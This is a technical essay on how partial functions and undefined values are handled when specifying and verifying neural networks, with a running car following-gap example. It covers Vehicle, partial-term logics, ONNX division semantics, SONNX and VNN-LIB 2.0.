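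The range test also can't detect a wrong unit. If the sensor reports kilometres per hour, a reading of 25 passes even though the car is travelling at only about 7 m/s.

### What network languages put into types

Types narrowed by conditions are also called refinement types. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that local robustness can be treated as one, since it narrows both the input type and the output type of the network. They cite 2020 work by Wen Kokke and colleagues as evidence that checking such types efficiently is still difficult.

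Kokke later co-authored Vehicle, a specification language that uses types more sparingly. In the 2025 paper *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues explain that proof assistants need outside help with networks because the largest network anyone had verified purely inside an interactive proof assistant had a few hundred neurons, whereas specialised verifiers could handle up to millions.

Vehicle's types record the shape of an array. In the Vehicle tutorial, "Tensor Real [5]" is the type of lists of five real numbers. Positions are numbered from 0, so a reference to position 5 is a type error. The range of each value goes into an ordinary function that returns true or false. For the following-gap network, the input type would be Tensor Real [1], and the range would be

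validInput x = 10 <= x ! 0 <= 30,

where "x ! 0" is the first entry of x. The property would then begin "forall x . validInput x => ...". Applying N to the list [60] remains well typed.

An author who forgets validInput therefore gets no type error. This does less harm than forgetting b ≠ 0 in Lean, which can produce a theorem about a filler value. N has real outputs at every speed, so without the range the verifier either proves a stronger claim about those outputs or finds a counterexample such as 60.

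Keeping the condition as a true-or-false expression also suits Vehicle's compiler, which translates the property into three forms. For training, the compiler turns the property into a number that measures how badly the network violates it. For verification, it produces queries for the verifier Marabou. It also exports the property to the proof assistant Agda. There the property does become a type, which a proof about the surrounding program can use.

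CAISAR, another platform for specifying and verifying networks, puts even less into types. Its language comes from WhyML, an existing language for program verification, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that it cannot record the dimensions of an input in a type. In their sample specification, the length of an image vector and the range of its values are both conditions inside the formula. CAISAR does connect to many more verifiers than Vehicle. (VNN-LIB, the query format that most verifiers share, left its types implicit before version 2.0.)

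### The embedding gap

A network's inputs are numbers, but the people who write its requirements think in metres or in yes/no answers. Engineers therefore put an embedding function in front of the network to translate real-world quantities into numbers. Daggitt and colleagues use "embedding gap" to mean the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about real-world quantities with proofs about the numbers.

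Their example is a simulated car on a straight road 6 units wide, with a crosswind and a position sensor that may be off by 0.25. The proof that the car stays on the road has three parts:

1. If the controller meets a certain requirement, the car stays on the road.
2. If the network satisfies a certain condition on its numbers, the controller meets that requirement.
3. The network satisfies that condition.

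Agda handles part 1 and Marabou handles part 3. The gap is in part 2. The controller's requirement applies when the last two position readings are both within 3.25 metres of the centre, which is half the road's width plus the sensor error. The embedding rescales positions from −4 to 4 metres onto the range 0 to 1, so 3.25 becomes (3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.90625, and −3.25 becomes 0.09375. The requirement itself says that the controller's output y, plus twice the current reading, minus the previous one, must lie between −1.25 and 1.25. One of the two resulting Marabou queries searches for a violation at the lower end:

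16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75.

Nobody could check this against the road by eye. In Vehicle, the user writes the requirement in metres, together with the embedding. The compiler derives the query from these and translates counterexamples back into metres.

The tutorial's example specifies an aircraft controller called ACAS Xu and gives raw measurements the type UnnormalisedInput. That type is only a second name for the network's input type, so the type checker would accept raw metres and radians passed straight to the network. Distinct types for raw and normalised values could in principle prevent this.

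The yes/no field that Cordeiro and colleagues describe encodes "Yes" as 0.0 and "No" as 1.0, so the exact condition on the input is "x = 0 or x = 1". Each such "or" makes verification take much more computation, and twenty of these inputs have over a million combinations. The usual shortcut is to allow the whole interval 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, which also admits meaningless values such as 0.005.

A proof over the whole interval still covers both real answers, but a counterexample may be spurious. For example, imagine a network for a car at 20 m/s whose input t encodes whether the car is towing a trailer:

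G(t) = 50 − 80t + ReLU(120t − 60).

The network's recommended distance is 50 metres with a trailer (t = 0) and 30 metres without one (t = 1). Both satisfy the one-second rule, which requires 20 metres. But at t = 0.5 the network returns 10 metres, so a verifier searching the interval can report a violation there, even though a car can't have half a trailer. The engineer then has to discard the counterexample and still has no proof for the two real cases.

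### Lamport and Paulson on typed specifications

*Should Your Specification Language Be Typed?* (1999) is Leslie Lamport and Lawrence Paulson's debate about whether specification languages need types. It grew out of *Types Considered Harmful*, a diatribe Lamport wrote in 1995. The journal's editor proposed printing the diatribe with a rebuttal by Paulson, but the two decided to write a single paper.

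They propose using ordinary set theory without types instead, where a condition such as x ≠ 0 appears in the formula. On the value of 1/0, they write that "we don't know and we don't care", which amounts to leaving the value open, as SMT-LIB does. They concede that types help when a computer does the checking. People never write proofs for most specifications, and a type checker can find errors in them that would otherwise go unnoticed. Types also tend to reduce the human guidance that a theorem prover needs.

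But they warn that a type declaration can hide an assumption. Lamport wrote incorrect proofs for a few algorithms because he forgot that declaring n a natural number makes the step "the new n is n − 1" impossible at n = 0. The false declaration about the speed sensor has the same effect. Suppose we model the car's speed as rising by 1 m/s each second, and declare both the old and the new speed as trained speeds. At 30 m/s, no new speed has the right type, so the modelled car cannot accelerate. An engineer could then prove that the car never exceeds 30 m/s, but the proof would rest only on the declaration.

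They also object that type-checking may require most of the correctness proof. Vehicle's simulated car supports this. Its controller's requirement applies only while the readings stay within 3.25 metres. Showing that they do requires knowing that the car is still on the road, which is what the proof is meant to establish. Daggitt and colleagues prove it by induction over time steps. If the 3.25-metre limit were part of the controller's input type, showing that each call was well typed would require the same induction. Vehicle avoids this by leaving the limit in the formula.

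Lamport and Paulson suggest adding types to set theory as optional annotations that a computer checks and a user may override. This would give users helpful warnings without restricting what they can write.

All these arguments assume that somebody can write the condition down. Consider a network that finds lane markings in photographs of roads. A type can require an array of the right size with every pixel value between 0 and 1, which excludes a truncated file but admits random static. PVS would let an engineer declare a predicate "road_photo" without defining it and form a subtype from it. But then every call to the network would carry an obligation to prove that the image belongs to the subtype, and nobody could prove it. If the engineer defines the predicate as "close to some training image", the obligation becomes checkable, but nearly every new photograph a car takes will cause a type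 error.

Set theory has the same problem. A set-theoretic specification would begin "if x is a photograph of a road", and nobody could show that a given image meets this condition. Lamport's case for flexibility and Paulson's case for mechanical checking both matter much less here, because neither approach supplies the missing definition. Daggitt and colleagues accept the same limit for Vehicle, which they say does not yet apply easily to computer vision because the field lacks clear criteria of correctness.

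Types still have a small advantage over a condition in a theorem, which is easy to overlook when someone later calls the network. With an undefined "road_photo" subtype, PVS would generate a proof obligation at each call, and the unproved obligations would at least list every place where the program relies on its camera pointing at a road.

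## Logics in which a term may have no value

If an engineer declares N only on speeds from 10 to 30 m/s, PVS rejects the statement "N(60) ≥ 60" without assigning it a truth value. Lean and SMT-LIB accept the statement, but only because they give every function a value everywhere. Partial-term logics also accept it, but allow the term N(60) to have no value. Logicians disagree about the truth of the statement in that case.

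To compare their answers, let K be a partial version of the following-gap network, which agrees with N from 10 to 30 m/s and has no value at other speeds. On that range N(v) equals 2v − 10, so

K(v) = the g such that 10 ≤ v ≤ 30 and g = 2v − 10.

At 20 m/s, only g = 30 meets the condition. At 60 m/s, no g does, so K(60) has no value. Logicians call a phrase of the form "the x such that ..." a definite description, and it has a value only when exactly one thing fits. x/y is also a definite description, meaning "the z such that y · z = x". No z fits for 1/0 and every z fits for 0/0, so neither has a value.

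### Beeson's logic of partial terms

The logician Michael Beeson developed his logic of partial terms for constructive mathematics, where a term often stands for the result of running a program, and some programs never finish. *Arithmetical conservation results* (van den Berg and van Slooten, 2017) lists its rules in full. The formula t↓ means "t is defined" and is short for t = t. Ordinary logic has t = t as an axiom for every term, but Beeson's logic has it only for variables, which always have a value.

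Three strictness rules govern the other terms:

- c↓ for every constant c.
- If F(t₁, ..., tₙ)↓, then each of t₁, ..., tₙ is defined.
- If R(t₁, ..., tₙ) is true, then each of t₁, ..., tₙ is defined.

Here F is any basic function and R any basic relation. By the second rule, 0 · (1/0) has no value, even though 0 times any number is 0. The third rule covers equality, so 1/0 = 1/0 is false. The formula t = t can therefore be used to test whether t is defined.

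The rules for "for all" and "there exists" also change:

- From "A(x) for all x" and t↓, infer A(t).
- From A(t) and t↓, infer "A(x) for some x".

Ordinary logic omits t↓ from both rules. If we omitted it here, the first rule would let us infer 1/0 = 1/0 from "x = x for all x", and so prove that 1/0 is defined. The second would let us infer from the true statement "not (1/0 = 1/0)" that some x is not equal to itself. The condition t↓ resembles the hypothesis b ≠ 0 in Lean's cancellation theorem, but it is part of the rules of the logic and applies to every function.

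Because equality is false between undefined terms, the logic has a second, weaker equality. The formula s ≃ t is short for

if s↓ or t↓, then s = t.

When neither term is defined, the "if" part is false and s ≃ t holds. So 1/0 ≃ 2/0 is true although 1/0 = 2/0 is false. If s ≃ t, anything true of one term is true of the other, so either can replace the other in a proof.

The relation ≃ recovers some of the convenience that Lean's users get from filler values. Buzzard's favourite example, (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c, holds in Lean without a condition on c. It also holds without a condition in Beeson's logic if ≃ replaces the equals sign, because neither side has a value at c = 0. But x/x ≃ 1 fails at x = 0, where only the right side has a value.

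In Beeson's logic, adding a function symbol defined by a formula lets us prove nothing new in the old vocabulary, provided the formula holds of at most one output for each input. Van den Berg and van Slooten cite this result. In ordinary logic, the formula must instead hold of at least one output for every input. The description of K meets the condition for Beeson's logic because 2v − 10 is a single number, so K can be added without specifying what happens at 60.

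The strictness rule for relations covers only atomic formulas, meaning those without "not", "and", "or" or quantifiers. *A fibrational study of realizability toposes* (2014) warns that a true compound formula containing a term t does not show that t has a value, and gives the counterexample "not (t = t)", which is true exactly when t has no value.

Other logicians have kept t = t as a law for all terms. *Truth-value semantics and functional extensions for classical logic of partial terms* (2011) does this, so it has to exempt equality from strictness. Otherwise, every term would count as defined. In that logic, 1/0 = 1/0 is true, as it is in Lean and SMT-LIB, but other basic relations still hold only between defined terms.

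Beeson's rules fit the "computed" sense of "defined" most naturally, since his undefined terms include programs that never return a value. Proof theorists still use them for this purpose. For example, *Conservativity of Type Theory over Higher-order Arithmetic* (van den Berg and Otten, 2023) uses a higher-order version to compare what type theory and arithmetic can prove about the natural numbers. But the rules apply whatever the reason for the missing value, so an engineer can also use them when leaving K(60) undefined because the training data do not reach 60 m/s.

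### Farmer's type theory and Alonzo

William Farmer started from the way mathematicians already write. Farmer (2008), in *Andrews' Type Theory with Undefinedness*, describes a traditional approach with three principles:

1. Variables and constants always have a value.
2. A compound term may lack one, either because it applies a function outside its domain or because it contains a description that fits nothing or too many things.
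3. A formula is always true or false. A predicate applied to an undefined term is false.

Philosophers call a logic "free" when it drops the assumption that every term stands for something. A free logic is "negative" if every atomic formula containing an undefined term is false, as in Farmer's system. It is "positive" if some such formulas can be true, and "neutral" if such formulas have no ordinary truth value.

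Farmer builds these principles into a version of Church's type theory, a logic of functions and predicates on which several proof assistants are based. The original version, by Peter Andrews, has five axiom schemas (patterns that each generate many axioms) and one rule of inference. Farmer's version has thirteen schemas and two rules. Seven of the schemas deal directly with definedness. Among other things, they ensure that applying a function to an undefined argument gives an undefined result, and that applying a predicate to one gives false. As in Beeson's logic, instantiating "for all x" with a term requires a proof that the term is defined.

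Farmer proves that every theorem of this system is valid and that every valid formula has a proof. He had published a similar logic earlier, on which the proof assistant IMPS is based, but the completeness proof for that logic contained a mistake. He set out the argument in more detail for the 2008 system.

The main benefit is brevity. In calculus, a function f is continuous at a if its limit there equals its value there:

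lim f(x) as x approaches a = f(a).

In *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility*, Farmer (2026) points out that in his current logic, Alonzo, the equation lim_{x→a} f(x) = f(a) means that the limit exists, f has a value at a, and the two are equal. In a system that gives undefined terms filler values, the equation can hold by accident. For example, sin(1/x) oscillates ever faster near 0 and has no limit there. If the system sets both the missing limit and 1/0 to 0, the equation becomes 0 = sin(0), which is true, although the function is not continuous at 0.

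Alonzo follows the same three principles, but no proof assistant implements it yet. *Monoid Theory in Alonzo* (Farmer and Zvigelsky, 2023) formalises a body of algebra in it, using ordinary written proofs and no software except typesetting macros. This shows that Alonzo can express a substantial piece of mathematics. So far, the evidence that a computer can check proofs in a logic of this kind comes from IMPS, and Farmer expects that a proof assistant could implement Alonzo in much the same way that IMPS implements its own logic.

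### Two wordings of the same requirement

Under the following-gap requirement, the recommended gap must be at least v metres. An engineer could write this as "K(v) ≥ v" or as "not (K(v) < v)". If K is a total, real-valued function, the two formulas are equivalent.

For K they disagree at 60 m/s. Alonzo takes ≤ as basic, and Farmer and Zvigelsky list the other comparisons as abbreviations:

- a ≥ b stands for b ≤ a.
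- a < b stands for a ≤ b and a ≠ b.

K(60) has no value, so both 60 ≤ K(60) and K(60) ≤ 60 are false. The first wording fails at 60 m/s because "K(60) ≥ 60" is false. The second holds because "K(60) < 60" is also false, which makes "not (K(60) < 60)" true. Beeson's logic gives the same results if ≥ and < are both basic relations, because strictness makes both false. Floating-point comparisons with NaN also follow this pattern.

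This could cause a verifier to report a proof of a property that fails. Suppose the precondition is "10 ≤ v ≤ 60" and a programmer codes the violation of K(v) ≥ v as K(v) < v, which is harmless for total functions. The verifier finds no counterexample, since K(v) < v is false at every speed in the range, and reports a proof. If the programmer had coded the violation as "not (K(v) ≥ v)", the verifier would have found the counterexample v = 60.

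Valmari and Hella object to negative free logic for this reason. Their example is the school exercise

3√(|x| − 1) ≥ x + 1.

In negative free logic, the inequality 3√(|x| − 1) ≥ x + 1 is false at x = 0 because the left side has no value there, so 0 is correctly not a solution. But if "<" is defined as an abbreviation for "not ≥", then 3√(|x| − 1) < x + 1 is true at 0, and 0 becomes a solution of that inequality. Valmari and Hella complain that users would have to remember which symbols give "true" for undefined terms and which give "false". Making both symbols basic avoids the unwanted solution, but then the logic needs two sets of axioms for what is essentially one ordering, and users can no longer replace "not ≥" with "<".

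Alonzo's abbreviations avoid the problem for "<" but not for "≠". In Alonzo, a ≠ b stands for "not (a = b)", so K(60) ≠ 60 is true. The statement 1/0 ≠ 1/0 is also true, though it is false in most proof assistants.

The objection is fair for pupils solving inequalities, but the difference between the two wordings can be useful in a specification. If a driver-assistance system shows no recommendation at 60 m/s, it is true that the system never recommends too short a gap at that speed, and false that it recommends a long enough one. A safety engineer might want either requirement. Farmer's logic gives the correct answer to both, provided that the engineer knows they differ and chooses the wording deliberately.

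### A third truth value

Howard Barringer, Jen Huan Cheng and Cliff Jones proposed another solution in *A Logic Covering Undefinedness in Program Proofs* (1984). They designed their Logic of Partial Functions for use with the Vienna Development Method (VDM), which is used to specify programs and develop them step by step. According to *Bunch theory* (2019), VDM is one of several formalisms that treat a function as a set of input–output pairs, so that f(x) means "the y paired with x".

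In the Logic of Partial Functions, a formula that contains an undefined term may itself be undefined. It then has neither of the usual truth values, and logicians often write U for its status, alongside T for true and F for false. The negation of an undefined formula is also undefined. The other connectives follow tables that Stephen Kleene had introduced for partial functions:

| A | B | A and B | A or B | if A then B |
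|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | T | T |
| T | F | F | T | F |
| T | U | U | T | U |
| F | T | F | T | T |
| F | F | F | F | T |
| F | U | F | U | T |
| U | T | U | T | T |
| U | F | F | U | U |
| U | U | U | U | U |

In the table, a compound formula has a truth value whenever its defined parts are enough to determine one. "A or B" is true if either half is true, even if the other is undefined. Quantifiers work the same way. "A(x) for all x" is false if A(x) is false for at least one x, true if A(x) is true for every x, and undefined otherwise.

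Under Kleene's tables, the claim that PVS rejects, that subp(i, j) = i − j or subp(j, i) = j − i, is true. When i and j differ, only one of the calls finishes, so one half of the claim is true and the other is undefined, which makes the whole claim true whichever half comes first. A program that evaluates "or" by Kleene's table must run both halves at once, because if it ran them in order it might never reach the call that finishes. The claim is also true in Farmer's logic, where the half whose call doesn't finish is false.

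The drawback is that some laws of ordinary logic fail. In ordinary logic, "A or not A" is always true (the law of excluded middle). Here, if A is undefined, so are "not A" and "A or not A". "1/0 = 0 or 1/0 ≠ 0" is therefore not a theorem. Even "if A then A" is undefined when A is.

In ordinary logic, a mathematician who assumes A and derives B may conclude "if A then B". In the Logic of Partial Functions, that step also requires a proof that A is either true or false. Otherwise, a mathematician could prove "if A then A" by assuming A and repeating it, even when A is undefined and "if A then A" is therefore undefined too. Barringer, Cheng and Jones supply an operator Δ to state this condition, where ΔA is true if A has a truth value and false if it doesn't.

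Applied to the following-gap network, the designs compare as follows:

| Statement | N as trained | K, Beeson or Farmer | K, Logic of Partial Functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap at 60 m/s equals itself | true | false | undefined |
| The gap at 60 m/s is at least 60 | false | false | undefined |
| The gap at 60 m/s is less than 60 | true | false | undefined |
| Not (the gap at 60 m/s is less than 60) | false | true | undefined |
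| For all v from 10 to 60, the gap is at least v | false | false | undefined |
| For all v from 10 to 60, not (the gap is less than v) | false | true | undefined |
| For all v, if 10 ≤ v ≤ 30, then the gap is at least v | true | true | true |

In the Logic of Partial Functions, the two wordings of the requirement agree again, since both are undefined at 60 m/s. The last row is true in every column because the "if" part is false at 60 m/s, and Kleene's table then makes the conditional true whatever the "then" part is. An engineer who states the precondition correctly can therefore use any of these logics.

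If the precondition is too wide, the specification is undefined, and somebody must decide what a verifier should report. Treating "undefined" as a failure is cautious, but a failure at 60 m/s could then mean either that the gap is too short or that there is no gap, and the engineer would need to know which.

### Valmari and Hella's alternative

Valmari and Hella also use Kleene's tables for "and", "or" and "not". Their main reason comes from the way pupils solve the exercise with |x|, which is to split it into two cases:

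(x < 0 and 3√(−x − 1) ≥ x + 1) or (x ≥ 0 and 3√(x − 1) ≥ x + 1).

The first square root has a value only if x ≤ −1, and the second only if x ≥ 1, so at least one of them is undefined for every real number. If the pupil first restricted x to numbers at which everything is defined, no numbers would remain. PVS would reject the formula too, because x < 0 does not guarantee that −x − 1 is at least 0.

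Kleene's tables give the solutions the teacher would expect, x ≤ −1 and 2 ≤ x ≤ 5. At x = 3 the first bracket is "false and undefined", which is false. The second bracket is true because 3√2 ≈ 4.24 ≥ 4, so the whole formula is true. At x = 0 the first bracket is false and the second is "true and undefined", so the formula is undefined and 0 is not a solution.

Valmari and Hella express definedness with ordinary formulas rather than an added operator like the VDM logic's Δ. Each function comes with a formula for where it has a value, such as y ≠ 0 for x/y. A simple algorithm combines these into a definedness formula for any larger expression. For √x/(x − 2), it requires x ≥ 0 for the root and x − 2 ≠ 0 for the division. The resulting formula is never undefined.

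Kleene's connectives are regular, which means that if a formula's truth depends on the value of some term, the formula is undefined whenever that term is. Valmari and Hella use regularity to justify two replacements that let a user remove the third truth value from a proof. If a part A of a formula is inside an even number of negations (including none), the user may replace A with "A is defined and A". If A is inside an odd number, the user may replace it with "A is not defined, or A". Neither replacement changes which cases make the whole formula true.

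For K, the definedness formula is 10 ≤ v ≤ 30, and the replacements give:

- "K(v) ≥ v" becomes "10 ≤ v ≤ 30 and K(v) ≥ v".
- "not (K(v) < v)" becomes "not (v < 10 or v > 30 or K(v) < v)".

At 60 m/s both wordings are false, so they now have the same truth value there, and a missing value can no longer make either one pass. Inside the range, K equals N, so the engineer can now replace K with N and give the formula to a verifier that supports only total functions.

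An operator like Δ breaks regularity because ΔA is false, not undefined, when A is undefined. After using it in one replacement, a user can't be sure that the next replacement is sound. Valmari and Hella avoid this problem by using only ordinary vocabulary in their definedness formulas. They also prove that their system is complete, and believe this is the first completeness proof for a system that expresses definedness this way.

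However, the replacements require a formula for the domain of each function. For division and square roots, that formula is a line of school mathematics. For K, the engineer chose the range 10 to 30. The replacements apply this choice correctly throughout a long specification, but they don't establish whether 10 to 30 was the right range.

### What programmers expect

Patrice Chalin asked software developers how to interpret assertions that contain undefined expressions. An assertion is a condition that a programmer writes into the code and expects to hold when the program reaches it. Valmari and Hella report that over 200 developers took part. The options were "true", "false", "error/exception" and "other", and between 74% and 91% chose "error/exception", depending on the situation. One of the situations was a programming version of "1/0 = 0 or 1/0 ≠ 0", which is true in Lean, in SMT-LIB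 and in Farmer's logic.

Valmari and Hella cite the survey as evidence that many people consider an undefined formula neither true nor false, even if that means giving up excluded middle. The survey does show that the developers didn't want such an assertion to pass unnoticed, but it is weaker evidence for Kleene's tables in particular. In most programming languages, evaluating 1/0 with whole numbers stops the program with an error, so the developers may have been describing what their programs do. A program that evaluates "1/0 = 0 or 2 = 2" from left to right also stops with an error, whereas Kleene's table makes the formula true. Neither approach makes "1/0 = 0 or 1/0 ≠ 0" true, so answers to that question can't show which one the developers had in mind.

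The Java Modeling Language (JML), which programmers use to write specifications inside Java code, originally gave undefined expressions an unspecified value, much as SMT-LIB does for real division. Under that rule, an assertion such as 1/0 = 1/0 was true even though evaluating it in Java would raise an exception. Chalin argued for a stricter rule, which JML adopted, that an assertion holds only if evaluating it gives "true" without raising an exception.

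If K were a Java method that raised an exception at 60 m/s, both "K(60) ≥ 60" and "not (K(60) < 60)" would fail under this rule. A programmer who wants to allow the system to return no value at 60 m/s has to say so in the assertion, for example by writing "v > 30 or K(v) ≥ v". At 60 m/s Java evaluates the first half as true and never calls K. This seems the safest convention for engineers who may not have noticed that a value is missing, because they get the permissive reading only if they write it explicitly.

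### Partial functions in models of physical systems

Partial functions are common in models of cars, aircraft and other machines that combine computer control with physical motion. Suppose a car at v metres per second can slow down by b metres per second each second. It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so a safety condition might be

gap ≥ v²/(2b).

If the brakes fail completely, b is 0 and the stopping distance has no value. Lean's filler value would make the distance 0, so any gap would satisfy the condition. The condition is false in Farmer's logic and undefined in the Logic of Partial Functions, so an engineer could not prove in either logic that a car without brakes is safe.

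KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for such systems. It uses differential dynamic logic, in which a model can mix program steps with differential equations. Its users often need division, roots and absolute values, but the theory behind the logic did not officially cover terms without a value. In *dLι*, Bohrer, Fernández and Platzer (2019) extended it to a free logic that covers these terms by adding definite descriptions. For instance, the square root of x becomes "the y such that y ≥ 0 and y · y = x", which has no value for negative x.

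Users could in principle eliminate each description by rewriting the formula around it, but Bohrer and colleagues consider this completely impractical. They also had to check that descriptions work safely with differential equations, because a partial function can cause problems even at inputs where it has a value. For example, if x starts at 0 and grows at the rate √x, it could stay at 0 forever or follow x = t²/4, which grows at the rate t/2 = √x. The equation has two solutions from the same starting point, so a rule that assumes a unique solution would be unsound.

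A solution can also end early. If x starts at 1 and changes at the rate −1/x, then x = √(1 − 2t), which reaches 0 at t = 0.5. At that moment −1/x has no value, so the equation doesn't determine what happens next. A proof about later times would be about a solution that doesn't exist. Bohrer and colleagues prove that their combination of free logic and differential equations is sound, meaning that every statement provable in it is true.

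*Semantics and Axiomatization for Stochastic Differential Dynamic Logic* (2021) also includes definite descriptions in the logic it develops for systems with random disturbances. *Implicit Definitions with Differential Equations for KeYmaera X* (Gallicchio, Tan and colleagues, 2022) takes a narrower approach, adding a package to the prover that lets users define smooth functions through formulas describing their graphs. The package could not define the following-gap network, whose graph has corners at 5 and 30 m/s. Definite descriptions don't require smoothness, and the one for K takes a single line, although someone still has to supply the numbers 10 and 30.

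## ONNX and VNN-LIB 2.0: operators and queries without a value

The partial network K has no value at 60 m/s because an engineer designed it that way. A network can also fail to return a value by accident, for instance when it divides an integer by zero, and it is then undefined in the computed sense. The correct behavior in that case depends on the standard that defines the network's operations, and whether a verifier detects the failure depends on the standard for writing queries.

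### How an ONNX file describes a network

Engineers often train a network with one program and run it with another, and ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is the usual file format for moving it between them. The official ONNX specification defines a model of computation graphs, data types and built-in operators. Each node of a graph applies one operator to tensors, and the edges carry the results to other nodes. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) counts 193 operators. Many are simple, such as ReLU or Gather, which picks out the entries of one tensor at positions listed in another.

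An ONNX model also stores constants such as the network's trained weights, and each node specifies both its operator and the operator's version, as *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) explains. The version matters because the developers revise operators; division, for example, is on its fifth version.

Suppose the driver-assistance system should give its recommended gap in seconds. A small invented network for this doubles the speed v, applies ReLU and divides by v:

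H(v) = ReLU(2v)/v.

At 20 m/s the gap is 40 metres, and 40/20 = 2 seconds. H returns 2 seconds at every positive speed, which is well above the one second that the requirement demands. When the car stops at a red light, however, the division node computes 0/0. (Dividing the following-gap network's output by v would cause the same trouble, since N(0) is also 0. But N breaks the one-second rule at low speeds anyway, which would obscure the effect of the division.)

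ONNX's reference page for the division operator, *Div*, lists eight integer types and four floating-point types as allowed inputs. It explains how to combine tensors of different shapes and specifies that integer division rounds towards zero, so that −3/2 is −1, but it gives no result for an integer divided by zero. Its test examples don't cover that case either, because they make each integer divisor by adding 1 to a random integer from 0 to 23. A program can therefore pass all of them whatever it does with a zero divisor.

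The page also has no rule for −128 divided by −1 in the type int8, whose values run from −128 to 127. The exact answer is 128, which doesn't fit.

### A crash in ONNX Runtime

ONNX Runtime is a widely used program for running ONNX models. In early 2026, someone reported on the bug tracker of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, that a model could crash ONNX Runtime by dividing an int8 tensor by 0. The runtime's developers recorded this as issue 27686 and fixed it in March with change 27693, *Fix integer division by zero crash in CPU EP Div operator*.

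ONNX Runtime performs this division in C++, where integer division by zero is "undefined behaviour", so the language places no requirement on what the program does. In this case the processor raised a hardware exception, which ended the process. Floating-point division by zero returns infinity or NaN instead.

After the fix, the operator checks an integer divisor for zeros before dividing and returns an error if it finds any. It checks once during set-up if the divisor is a constant stored in the model, and on every run otherwise. About a week later, the developers made the same repair to the remainder operator in ONNX Runtime's *Fix integer modulo by zero crash in CPU EP Mod operator*.

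The result of H for a stationary car therefore depends on how somebody runs it or reasons about it:

| Treatment of H | Result at v = 0 |
|---|---|
| float32 numbers | NaN |
| int8 numbers, before the fix | the process crashes |
| int8 numbers, after the fix | an error |
| Lean's real numbers | 0 |
| SMT-LIB's real numbers | open |

The crash and the error both conform to the ONNX page because it has no rule against either. The repair covers only zeros, so it does not specify what happens when −128 is divided by −1.

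George and colleagues cite studies of deep-learning bugs in which many failures came from ordinary mismatches, such as wrong tensor shapes or conversions between number types. H could fail in the same way, because engineers often convert networks to small integers for speed, and this conversion would turn a NaN at the red light into an error.

A NaN is easier to overlook than an error, because a later operation in the network can replace it with an ordinary number. Suppose another ReLU follows the division. One program might compute it as "if x > 0, return x, otherwise return 0", and another as "if x < 0, return 0, otherwise return x". They give the same result for every number, but NaN fails both tests, so the first program returns 0 and the second returns NaN. With the first program, the driver of the stationary car sees a recommended gap of 0 seconds, and nothing shows that a division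 failed. The usual formula for ReLU, max(0, x), doesn't determine which program is right unless the definition of "max" covers NaN.

### Preconditions and proofs in SONNX

A working group called SONNX (Safe ONNX) is writing more precise operator definitions for safety-critical systems such as aircraft. Its members include Airbus, Thales and several research institutes. In *SONNX*, Jenn describes the aim as a safety profile that meets industrial requirements without diverging from ONNX.

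In 2026, the SONNX group published formal definitions of some operators in *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. Each operator has a document for human readers that describes it in words, mathematics and examples, and lists the restrictions that ONNX and the safety profile place on the operator's inputs. The group then translates this document into Why3, a platform for proving programs correct.

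A function in Why3 has a contract. Its preconditions follow the word "requires", and its postconditions follow the word "ensures". An illustrative contract for int8 division might be:

- requires b ≠ 0
- requires that a = −128 and b = −1 do not both hold
- ensures that the result is a/b rounded towards zero.

Why3 generates a proof obligation for the function's preconditions wherever a program calls it. An integer version of H would therefore need a proof that v ≠ 0, which is impossible if v is a car's speed and the car can be stationary. As in PVS, the engineer would have to test for zero first and decide what to return in that case.

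The guide to the repository lists addition, sigmoid, convolution and matrix multiplication, but not division, logarithm or square root. None of the four listed operators is mathematically undefined at particular values, as division is when the divisor is 0. Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), does contain a division, but its divisor is always greater than 1. The restrictions on the four operators mostly concern shape. For example, two matrices can be multiplied only if the first has as many columns as the second has rows. An operator like division will be a harder test of the method, because its restriction depends on values that the rest of the network computes.

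The proofs connect two descriptions of each operator. For the addition of two tensors with 2 rows and 3 columns, the argument goes like this:

1. The abstract description gives the mathematics. The entry of the result in row i and column j is the sum of the two entries in that position.
2. The concrete description is a program that works on data laid out as in C. C stores the six entries in one line, row after row, so the entry in row i and column j is at position 3i + j, counting from 0. The program runs through the positions and adds.
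3. A proof shows that the program refines the mathematics. If the two input arrays represent tensors A and B, the output array represents A + B.
4. Why3 translates the program into C code.

The proof is about the program in Why3, so a user must still trust the translation into C and the C compiler.

Critical Software's *Dependable AI*, an announcement by a member company, adds that a second paper does the same for whole graphs. That paper's abstract description of a graph leaves the order of independent nodes open, so a program may compute either ReLU first in the following-gap network. The concrete implementation fixes an order, and the researchers prove that this implementation is correct and always gives the same result.

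The company suggests using the verified code as an oracle, so that developers can compare a faster program's outputs with it. This works only for inputs that satisfy the preconditions. For 1/0 there would be no reference output, and two programs could still behave differently. But developers could at least learn from the contract that the result is unspecified, which readers of the current *Div* page have to infer because the page doesn't mention the case.

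### From VNN-LIB 1.0 to 2.0

To verify a network, an engineer gives a verifier an ONNX file and a query. VNN-LIB is the common language for these queries. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes its first version. In that version, X0, X1 and so on stand for the network's inputs, and Y0, Y1 and so on stand for its outputs. The query for the following-gap network would assert 10 ≤ X0, X0 ≤ 30 and Y0 < X0, and any input that makes all three true is a counterexample.

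VNN-LIB 1.0 had no exact grammar, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) report in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that verifiers came to accept incompatible variants of the format. It also had no way to specify which kind of numbers a query used, and no rule for turning a query into an exact mathematical question. Without such a rule, nobody can prove that a verifier answers queries correctly.

SMT-LIB solved these problems years ago, but its queries contain everything the solver needs. A VNN-LIB query refers to a network in another file, a deliberate choice that lets engineers verify the exact file they will deploy. But the query's meaning then depends on the meaning of ONNX, which has no formal semantics and keeps changing. Roy and colleagues note that the SONNX group had not announced a release date.

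Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025, together with software for reading it.

### The network theory

Roy and colleagues avoid having to define ONNX. They list what any format for networks must provide and define VNN-LIB in terms of that list, which they call a network theory. It includes:

- the number types, such as float32 and int8, with the set of values that each type represents
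- rules for deciding whether a model has given input and output types
- for each model and each of its outputs, the mathematical function that computes that output
- the meaning of comparisons, addition, subtraction and multiplication.

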